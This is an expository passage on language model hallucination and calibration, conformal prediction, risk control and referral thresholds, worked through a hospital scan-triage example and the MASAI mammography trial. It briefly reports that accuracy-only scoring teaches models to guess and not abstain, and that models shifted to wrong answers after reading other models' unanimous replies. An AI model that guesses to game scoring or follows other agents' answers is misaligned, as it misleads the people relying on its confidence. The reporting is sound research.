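The hospital's accuracy score has a similar fault. If the model estimates a 30% chance of an urgent finding, releasing the patient counts as correct seven times in ten. A vendor who trains the model for accuracy alone will teach it to release that patient.

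#### Assumptions and objections

The proof assumes an idealised setting with error-free text and a finite set of plausible statements, and the 20% result also assumes facts that follow no pattern. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defined a fact as anything the source documents contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia leaves out. The newer version avoids this by dividing statements into valid and erroneous from the start, but it treats every error as equally bad.

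Papers also disagree about how much the scoring matters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucinations, which scoring amplifies. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. That is true in principle, but abstaining works only as well as the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment with paired answers, abstaining cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by 19 points, leaving 9, but also cut its right answers by 10 points.

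The claim about incentives has some experimental support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards affect guessing, but it is weaker evidence that public leaderboards keep developers from changing the rewards. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure. Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, who worked at OpenAI when they made the argument, put much of the responsibility on benchmarks that others run.

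### Calibration in recent models

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does.

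To vary difficulty without changing the task, the researchers asked the models to predict the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also stated how likely their guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real chance. The models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year margin, where the real chance was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where the real chance was 92%.

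The models that reason at length did far better on this task:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with the real chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models were better at judging their guesses, not at making them. But these questions make their difficulty obvious, since a one-year margin is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year one. The models may also have seen the life tables in training. The result doesn't show that reasoning models can tell which of two similar-looking questions they will get wrong.

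More recent reasoning models were still overconfident on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how many points they would lose for an error. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, and no model reached 30% accuracy. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a hallucination rate, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

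Discrimination has improved less clearly than calibration, as Rabanser and colleagues found with AI agents. Recent models' stated confidence seems good enough to show which kinds of task are harder. There is much less evidence that it can distinguish wrong answers from right ones within one kind of task, which is what the hospital would use it for.

### Whether confidence drops on strange errors

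Even the weak AUROCs above are better than chance, so language models tend to be at least slightly more confident when right than when wrong. Schneier and Sanders's claim that they are equally confident in both cases is therefore too strong in general, but it may be nearly true for the errors that people find strange. None of these studies compares confidence on strange errors with confidence on ordinary ones, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence.

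Many strange errors occur on questions that look easy to people. If a model has learned from human writing which questions call for doubt, its stated confidence should stay high on those questions. The hard-easy effect supports this expectation, because when accuracy falls, confidence falls less. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances, a different kind of confidence, also tended to stay high until just before it lost its ring of stones.

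Comparing several samples can reveal errors that a single output hides. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, but the model gave 2 or 3, and two other models gave answers as high as 6 and 7. Each reply was a bare number with no sign of doubt, but the variation between replies would have exposed the problem. Comparing samples would not expose a strange error that repeats, such as a release based on the scanner marker, because the replies would agree.

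The hospital can test this on its own model by calculating the AUROC for only the scans that doctors find easy. It will need a large sample, because at the error rates assumed earlier, 1,000 scans contain nine errors on easy scans. To collect 90 such errors, the hospital would have to label about 10,000 scans.

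## Statistical guarantees built on confidence scores

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to turn a confidence score, which guarantees nothing by itself, into a set of possible answers. The method guarantees how often these sets will contain the true answer. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. It works with any score, whether it comes from output probabilities, repeated samples or an ensemble.

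### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model gives a probability to each of several diagnoses, and the hospital has 999 scans with known diagnoses that the vendor did not use in training. The hospital wants the sets to miss the true diagnosis at most 5% of the time, so α = 0.05. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used procedure, split conformal prediction:

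1. Score each of the n held-out scans by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the cut-off, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here it is the 950th score, because 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.
4. For a new scan, score every possible diagnosis in the same way, and output all those that score no higher than the cut-off.

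If the 950th score is 0.90, the set contains every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 10%. A scan rated 60% bleed, 25% tumour, 11% cyst and 4% fracture gets a set of three diagnoses, while a scan rated 97% normal gets a set of one.

The proof assumes only that the 1,000 scans (the 999 old ones and the new one) are exchangeable. If no scores are tied, the score of the new scan's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. In the lowest 950 places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis with a probability of 95%. Ties can only raise this probability.

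The proof does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would still have the promised coverage, but each would be a large random selection of the possible answers. A model that is poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones therefore produces sets that are valid but too large to be useful.

### Guarantees on average and for one calibration set

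The 95% is an average over both the next patient and the choice of the 999 calibration scans. Once the hospital has set its cut-off, the true coverage is fixed but unknown. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that over repeated calibration sets it follows a Beta distribution, whose variance here is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For n = 999 and α = 0.05, coverage averages 95% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage slightly below 95%.

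*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the average guarantee, because an unlucky calibration set can lead to poor coverage. A hospital that calibrates once has to rely on that one set, but it can protect itself by choosing a more cautious cut-off. If it uses the 961st score instead of the 950th, at least 95% of calibration sets will give it coverage of 95% or more. A certificate for one hospital needs this kind of guarantee, which holds with high probability for the calibration set that the hospital used.

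For a 95% target, the two guarantees differ by only 11 places in the order, but they differ much more when the tolerated failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

### Limiting a chosen harm

Coverage counts all errors equally, so even the rule that releases everybody would have 97% coverage. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace coverage with a loss that the user chooses. Suppose the scan model gives each patient a probability of having an urgent finding, and the hospital refers everyone at or above some cut-off. The loss is 1 if it releases an urgent patient and 0 otherwise. The hospital starts with the most cautious cut-off and relaxes it as long as

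(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one case. With B = 1, α = 0.001 and 999 scans, the hospital can relax the cut-off only as far as it would still have released no urgent patient in the sample. With 1,999 scans, it could accept one such release.

Adding B treats the next patient's loss as the largest possible. If the hospital already knew that patient's loss, it could choose a cut-off at which the average loss over all n + 1 patients was at most α. By exchangeability, the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected loss would also be at most α. Assuming the largest loss can only make the cut-off more cautious, and a more cautious cut-off never increases the loss.

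Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of gut polyps, with a model that marks the pixels belonging to a polyp. The loss was the share of the polyp's pixels that the model missed, and the target was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, the average loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The guarantee on the average loss held, but by a rough calculation the loss exceeded 10% in more than four splits in ten. Some of the variation between splits comes from the limited number of test images.

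Building the guarantee into training can reduce the method's false positives. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned the same kind of tumour-marking model this way and cut the false positive rate by an average of 23% to 42% while keeping the limit on missed pixels.

The choice of loss needs medical judgement, because a model could find 90% of tumour pixels overall and still miss every small tumour. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites a study of body scans in which a single cut-off could guarantee a limit on missed tumour volume, but not on whole tumours missed. If the network gives no sign of a tumour, changing the cut-off can't recover it.

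#### Learn then Test

Conformal risk control limits the failure rate only on average over possible calibration sets, which is weak protection for the hospital because it has just one. After calibration on 999 scans, the expected failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, but about 37% of calibration sets would produce a cut-off whose failure rate exceeds that limit. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method whose guarantee holds with high probability for the calibration set in hand.

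The hospital lists candidate cut-offs, say 20. For each one, it calculates how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be if the failure rate were above the limit. This probability is called a p-value, and a cut-off passes if its p-value is low enough. Testing 20 cut-offs gives 20 chances of a lucky pass, so the hospital has to correct for this. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the tolerated 5% by 20, so a cut-off passes only if its p-value is at most 0.25%.

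The hospital can largely avoid that drawback by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It starts with the most cautious cut-off and stops at the first one that fails. It can then run each test at the full 5%, because it can accept an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes by luck.

| Method | Scans needed with no urgent patient released | Chance that the chosen cut-off exceeds the limit |
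| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal risk control | 999 | About 37% |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 2,995 | At most 5% |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni for 20 cut-offs | 5,989 | At most 5% |

The middle row requires exactly as many scans as the zero-failure bound did for a model whose cut-off was already chosen. But the sample contains about 90 urgent patients, and the cut-off must be low enough to refer them all. If the model gave one of them a 0.2% chance of an urgent finding, the hospital has to refer everyone at 0.2% or above, which could be most of its patients.

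Learn then Test also allows losses that can rise as a rule becomes more cautious. One example is the share of released patients who have an urgent finding, which can rise because caution reduces the number of patients released as well as the number of mistakes. Conformal risk control can fail badly with such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method's average guarantee to some of them, provided that the chosen cut-off is stable when the data change slightly.

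A user can set several limits at once. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 5% on the share of familiar images that a system rejected as unfamiliar, and a limit of 1% on the share of accepted images for which its sets missed the true label. The hospital could limit both missed urgent findings and referrals. If no cut-off satisfied both limits, Learn then Test would return none, and the hospital would know that the evidence did not support using the model in this way.

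### Groups and individual patients

Overall coverage, like average calibration, can be good even when the results for one group are poor. If the sets never contain the right diagnosis for the 5% of patients with metal implants but always do for the others, overall coverage is still 95%, so the guarantee still holds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for everyone under 25.

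A patient would rather have a guarantee that applies to people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues explain why no method can provide one without assumptions about the data. When patients differ on continuous measurements, there is almost never an earlier patient with exactly the same values, so the data can't rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at those values. A method that guaranteed coverage for every individual, whatever the data were like, would have to give almost everyone ranges of infinite average length.

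Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, that coverage reaches 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, including groups nobody named in advance. One way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell in a single group containing 10% of patients, its miss rate would be 0.5% / 10% = 5%. They proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution, which usually makes the ranges far too wide.

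The result still allows guarantees for groups chosen in advance. The hospital can calibrate separately on patients with implants. With 99 such patients, coverage in the group averages 95%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.7 points requires 999 such patients, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 20,000 scans.

Overall coverage can hide a higher error rate among the patients on whom the hospital acts. Suppose a model chooses between "urgent" and "not urgent", and half of its prediction sets contain both answers. Those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors fall in the other half. If overall coverage is 95%, the sets with a single answer are right only 90% of the time, and a hospital would be tempted to act on these without a doctor. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*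 (2026) studies how prediction sets are turned into actions. It argues that the clinically important failure is the unattended release of a patient who has the condition, which the usual guarantee does not directly limit.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend reporting the lowest coverage found in any named group and for any size of prediction set. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software for more general checks. These measurements have ordinary sampling error and don't extend the guarantee.

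### When the patients change

The proof fails if new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration patients. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that a change in the inputs alone can make coverage fail catastrophically. Researchers have developed several repairs, each of which requires some extra knowledge:

| Version | What it does | What the hospital must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted, for a change in the inputs | Gives more weight to calibration scans of kinds that have become more common | How much more common each kind is, and that the answer for a given image is unchanged |
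| Weighted, for a change in how common each answer is | Gives more weight to calibration scans with diagnoses that have become more common | The new share of each diagnosis, and that each diagnosis looks the same on scans as before |
| Adaptive | Moves the cut-off after every case | The true answer for each past case |

Suppose 10% of the calibration scans came from an older, grainier machine, which now produces 50% of the clinic's scans. The hospital gives each grainy scan a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. It then sets its cutoff at the score below which 95% of the total weight lies, with a small allowance for the new scan. The weights restore average coverage, but by a standard formula, the 999 weighted scans provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If the calibration set contained no grainy scans, weighting could not help.

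The weights are easy to calculate for two machines but much harder for free text. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them from numerical representations of the prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this gave better coverage under a shift than ordinary conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does not require the user to know the new mix of groups, but the guarantee for one of its methods requires a classifier that reliably estimates which group each case belongs to. With both approaches, part of the assurance depends on a second model, which also has to be checked.

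The adaptive version makes no assumption about how the patients change. It keeps a working error level and adjusts it after each case:

new level = old level + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Lowering the level makes the next sets larger. The level therefore stays steady when there are 19 successes for each miss.

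*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses this method in a control system that predicts what will happen next. Its bound on the long-run error rate includes a term that shrinks as the number of cases T grows. For a target error rate of 5%, this term is (0.95 + γ) / (γT). With γ = 0.01, it allows 9.6 percentage points of extra error over 1,000 cases and about one point over 10,000.

A control system can compare its prediction with what it observes a moment later, but the hospital may not learn for weeks that a released patient had a bleed, and may never learn it unless a doctor reviews the scan. At a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the same step size, the hospital would need the true answers for about 100,000 patients before the extra term fell to 1 in 1,000. The guarantee is also an average over time, so several good months can offset a bad one. That is acceptable when forecasting electricity demand but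 hard to justify to the patients seen in the bad month.

### Language models and agents

Any system can reach high coverage by listing every possible answer or by rarely answering. A coverage figure therefore means little without the size of the answer sets or the share of cases left to a person.

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) combined four openly available language models and calibrated them to 90% coverage on questions with four options. The combined system gave a single answer on about 45% of the questions, so a rule that referred the rest to a person would have referred more than half of all questions. With another common scoring rule, the answer sets contained 4.0 of the four options on average, so they ruled out almost nothing.

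For longer answers, developers usually apply conformal methods as a filter that deletes doubtful claims. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes earlier work in which deleting too many claims made the answers less useful. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual use of one cut-off for every prompt, however difficult or unusual, and instead adjusts the scores to each prompt. This keeps the average guarantee and makes coverage more even across different kinds of prompt.

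The filter can withhold most of a model's claims, even when the confidence score discriminates fairly well between true and false ones. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested a model that makes claims about whether objects are present in an image. To keep false claims at or below 5% of those it made, the model could assert only 18% of 1,440 candidate claims. At a limit of 20%, it could assert 40%. These figures use the cut-off that worked best on the test data, and the guaranteed figures were lower. The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.84, which is better than many of the scores discussed above.

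A medical system has the same problem. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that its system sent 90.4% of cases to specialists and approved none automatically, with potential critical misses in 0.8%. This may be appropriate caution, as the paper claims, but a system that approves nothing saves specialists little work, and 0.8% would be eight times the limit of the hospital in the running example.

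#### Guarantees over many steps

A guarantee for each step of an agent's task does not extend to the whole task. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts a run as covered only if the prediction set at every step contains the right answer. If each of ten steps misses 5% of the time, up to 50% of runs could contain a miss. The owner can lower the limit on misses to 0.5% per step, which makes the sets larger, or calibrate on complete runs and treat each run as a single case.

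Complete runs are exchangeable only if new runs resemble old ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's own actions cause new runs to differ. For instance, if a new cut-off makes a booking agent ask for help earlier, the agent will then face situations that were absent from the calibration runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) tries to deal with this by applying the control to how the agent chooses its actions. More caution then doesn't necessarily reduce the loss, so the method needs a different proof from the ordinary one.

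Other agents can also cause a shift. In Hu and Su's tests, coverage for the individual models fell from 90% to 74% after the models read unanimous wrong answers attributed to other models. The questions had not changed, so weighting them could not have helped.

Users also have to check which error a guarantee limits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot is about to fail. Its conformal guarantee limits false alarms during successful runs, and holds only approximately on tasks not used for calibration. It does not limit missed failures, which a safety auditor would care about more.

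### What an auditor could sign

If the hospital had used Learn then Test on 2,995 scans, an auditor could sign a statement, for example, that with 95% confidence this version of the model at this cut-off releases an urgent patient in at most 1 in 1,000 scans, provided that future scans come from the same population as the sample. The auditor would first have to check that the assumptions of the zero-failure bound held, that nobody had used the sample to train or select the model, and that the hospital had fixed the order of the cut-offs in advance.

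With only 999 scans and conformal risk control, the auditor could sign a statement about the procedure but not about this hospital's cut-off. The difference matters less to a vendor that calibrates the model separately at hundreds of similar hospitals. The average failure rate across them would be near or below the limit, although about 37% of the hospitals could be above it. A regulator might accept that average for a minor harm, but if the harm was a missed bleed, patients at a hospital above the limit would have good reason to object.

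An auditor can also test a coverage claim on fresh cases. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the exact distribution of the measured coverage, allowing for chance in both the calibration set and the test set. After calibration on 999 scans for 95% coverage, the measured coverage on 1,000 new scans should have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Coverage of 94% would be unremarkable, but 91% would be strong evidence of an error in the procedure or a change in the patients.

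The auditor could not certify that a particular patient has a 99.9% chance of being safe to release, that the limit holds for patients with implants if nobody tested them separately, or that it will still hold next year. Any signed statement would therefore need an expiry date, or a condition that doctors keep labelling a random sample of released patients.

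## Using confidence to act, abstain or refer

A method such as Learn then Test can show that a cut-off keeps missed urgent findings within the hospital's limit. But several cut-offs may meet that limit, and each sends a different number of patients to the doctors. To choose among them, the hospital has to weigh the harm of a missed urgent finding against the burden of a referral.

### The release threshold

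Suppose a missed urgent finding does as much harm as 200 referrals. Count each referral as a cost of 1 and the release of a healthy patient as 0. For a patient with probability p of an urgent finding, releasing costs 200p on average and referring costs 1. Releasing is the better choice when

200p < 1, or p < 0.5%

Chow published the general rule in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out for two possible answers. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, the system should answer only when its probability of being wrong is below c. With c = 0.2, it answers "urgent" when the probability of an urgent finding is above 80%, answers "not urgent" when it is below 20%, and refers the cases in between. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that referral is pointless once c exceeds 0.5, because even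 random guessing would have a lower expected loss. The scan model needs only the lower threshold, since a patient who probably has an urgent finding goes to a doctor anyway.

Somebody has to choose the figure of 200, and it is easy to miscount costs. In an example from Canal and colleagues, a player can keep $20 or give it up to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. They calculate that she should open the box if she is more than 25% sure it holds the money. But they subtract the $20 she gave up only when the box holds money, and not when it is empty. The threshold should be 20%, because a 20% chance of $100 is worth $20 on average.

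Wrong probabilities can do more damage. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 0.4% risk of an urgent finding. The rule releases them all because the expected loss from releasing each patient is equivalent to 0.8 referrals, compared with 1 for referring them. If the true risk is 2%, the expected loss from each release is 4 referrals, and all 100 should have been referred. Because the model is miscalibrated, about two of them go home with an urgent finding.

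*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* therefore describes Chow's rule as inappropriate when confidence scores are estimated inexactly from data, as they nearly always are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier work that found the same weakness and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The hospital could also use the model's scores only to rank scans, then choose a cut-off by counting the missed findings and referrals on labelled scans.

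### How many cases to hand over

Letting a model answer only when it is confident enough is called selective prediction. Its two basic measures are the share of cases the model handles and the error rate on those cases. Here are invented results for 10,000 scans, 300 of them urgent, with the lowest-scoring patients released first:

| Patients released | Urgent patients among them | Share of released patients who are urgent | Total cost, in referrals |
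| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | – | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 4,200 |
| 8,000 | 5 | 0.06% | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 20 | 0.22% | 5,000 |
| All 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 60,000 |

Releasing 8,000 patients minimizes total loss. The next 1,000 include 15 urgent patients, a rate of 1.5%, which is above the 0.5% threshold. The threshold applies to the risk of each additional patient released. A hospital that instead compared it with the average risk among all 9,000, which is only 0.22%, would release too many people.

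Each further referral achieves less. Referring the riskiest 1,000 patients stops 280 urgent patients from going home, and the next 1,000 referrals stop 15. Referring the last 6,000 stops one. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the general pattern, which goes back to Chow. On a curve of errors against referrals, the slope at any point equals the threshold that produces that point. The hospital should stop referring patients once 1,000 more referrals would prevent fewer than five missed findings.

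The hospital's limit of one urgent release per 1,000 scans still applies under the cost rule. Releasing 8,000 patients results in 0.5 urgent releases per 1,000 scans, which is within the limit. But if a staff shortage made each referral four times as costly, the threshold would rise to 2%, and releasing 9,000 patients would have the lowest total cost. The model would then release 2 urgent patients per 1,000 scans, which is above the limit. A fixed limit prevents the hospital from responding to a staff shortage by exposing patients to this much risk.

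### Confidence that is right where it matters

Decision calibration is a weaker requirement than ordinary calibration, because confidence has to be right only where it changes the choice. The earlier advice from Canal and colleagues to worry only about accuracy near the threshold needs some qualification. Small errors close to the threshold do little harm, because the two choices lead to almost the same loss there. Releasing a patient whose stated risk is 0.4% but whose true risk is 0.6% leads to a loss equal to 1.2 referrals, compared with 1 for referring the patient. The most harmful errors are those where the true risk is far on the other side of the threshold, whatever the stated risk. If two patients both have a true risk of 2%, releasing the one with a stated risk of 0.01% does as much harm as releasing the one with a stated risk of 0.4%. So the hospital should check everyone it plans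 to release, not only those near the threshold.

The most harmful errors in stated risk are also the easiest to detect. If doctors review 149 scans with a stated risk of about 0.4% and find nothing urgent, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true risk is below 2%. Showing that the risk is below 0.5% would take 598 scans with no urgent findings, and a model whose stated 0.4% was correct would pass that test only 9% of the time.

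A score that is good enough for one decision may not be good enough for another. The field clinic two days from a radiologist might release patients at a 2% risk, so errors in scores near 2% matter there but not at the hospital. A vendor that sells to both needs a score that is accurate at both thresholds.

### When no single probability is justified

After a change of scanner, the hospital may know only that a patient's risk lies between 0.1% and 3%. A worst-case rule considers every model consistent with the evidence and chooses the action whose highest expected loss is smallest. Releasing the patient could have an expected loss of up to 0.03 × 200 = 6, and referring has a loss of 1, so the hospital refers. If the range were 0.1% to 0.4%, the expected loss from releasing would be at most 0.8, and the hospital would release. In effect, the rule applies the threshold to the top of the range.

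This rule can be too cautious. With a range of 0.01% to 0.6%, a hospital following it refers the patient, although releasing would cost at most 0.2 more than referring and might cost 0.98 less. A hospital that instead minimised its largest possible regret, the difference in cost between its choice and the best one, would release the patient. But minimising regret does little to help a hospital keep a promise about its failure rate. If all patients on the new scanner share the same uncertainty, only the top of the range shows whether the hospital can stay within its limit.

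Owhadi and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to certification in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010). Engineers write down what they know about a system and its inputs, then calculate the highest and lowest failure probabilities consistent with that knowledge. There are three possible results:

- If the highest probability is within the tolerated limit, they certify the system.
- If even the lowest is above the limit, they reject it.
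- If the limit falls in between, they cannot decide and need more information.

If the scan model fails only on images with a blur score of 0.8 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the hospital knows only that the average score is 0.1, then at most 12.5% of images can be that blurred (0.1 / 0.8). That happens when those images score exactly 0.8 and the rest score 0. If the hospital also knows that the standard deviation is 0.1, the maximum falls to 2%. The minimum is zero in both cases, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model meets a limit of 0.1%.

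An obvious objection to the method is that a bound of 2% is useless to a hospital that needs 0.1%. A score of 0.8 is seven standard deviations above the average, so if blur followed a normal curve, such a score would occur about once in a trillion images. But the average and standard deviation don't justify assuming a normal curve, and the much wider 2% bound shows how much the smaller figure depends on that assumption.

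*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) reports that more information narrows the bounds but usually requires more computation. The method is most useful for physical systems, where engineers can relate failure to a few measured quantities. Nobody can describe the scan model's failures that way, so almost any pattern of failure remains possible until the hospital tests the model on a random sample.

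### Whether referral is safe

The calculations so far have given each referral a fixed cost of 1, which ignores the urgent cases that doctors miss. In the first example, doctors released one in 30 urgent patients. At the lowest-cost cut-off above, the model refers 295 of the 300 urgent patients, and doctors would send about 10 of those home. The model releases the other 5, so the hospital releases about 15 urgent patients per 10,000 scans, or 1.5 per 1,000. That exceeds the limit, even though the model's own releases are within it. If doctors had read every scan themselves, they would have released 10.

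Doctors may also read a scan differently when they know what the model concluded. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A doctor who sees a model's risk score of 1% may search the image less carefully than one who sees no score.

Adding a machine's advice doesn't always improve decisions, as an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays (mammograms) showed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a study in which radiologists found 34% more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, after the software was introduced. That increase could have been due to chance, and they did not find more invasive cancers. Other studies found that the software increased false alarms and costs, and its use in screening proved impossible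 to justify.

Referring only the difficult scans also changes the doctors' work. Suppose an easy scan takes one minute to read and a hard one takes five. Reading 900 easy scans and 100 hard ones then takes 1,400 minutes. A model that handled all the easy scans would cut the number the doctors read by 90% but their reading time by only 64%, and they would have no easy scans between the hard ones. Referred patients are also more likely to be urgent (15% at the cheapest cut-off in the table, compared with 3% of all patients), which could change how readily a doctor calls a scan urgent.

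A Spanish study of 31,301 women tested a plan much like the hospital's. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard reading with a strategy in which no radiologist read the mammograms that an AI system classified as low-risk. The study's abstract on cancer.fr reports that the strategy lowered radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detected cancers from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But a hospital that counted only the readings saved would miss that the strategy also led radiologists to recall 14.8% more women for further examination. The study could not show that this recall rate was acceptably close to the standard one.

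The higher detection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cancers were missed in the unread mammograms. Finding that out requires following the women for some time after screening.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) included such a follow-up. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the evidence for AI assistance with medical images is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested it in randomised trials.

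In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists always made the final decision.

Lång and colleagues report that, among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the program failed to score 306 examinations. Those examinations went through standard reading.

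| Risk score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The scores ranked the examinations well. In the lowest group, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer they found, so by the threshold rule, reading them is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is worse than doing 5,000 readings. But the table includes only the cancers that radiologists found, so the lowest group may have contained others. The scale's designers meant each score to cover about a tenth of examinations, but only 7% of the examinations here scored 10, so fewer women than expected had a second reader.

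The researchers let radiologists see the scores, hoping that knowing the risk would make them less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk examinations and less likely to miss cancers on high-risk ones. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 to 10, but radiologists read each image without the marks first. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false positives did not increase. However, this does not rule out too much trust in low scores, which would lead to missed cancers rather than false alarms. The researchers also warn that radiologists could come to rely more on the scores if studies show them to be safe.

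#### The results

Some missed cancers later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) contains the final comparison. The numbers of readings and detected cancers come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the numbers of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

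| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

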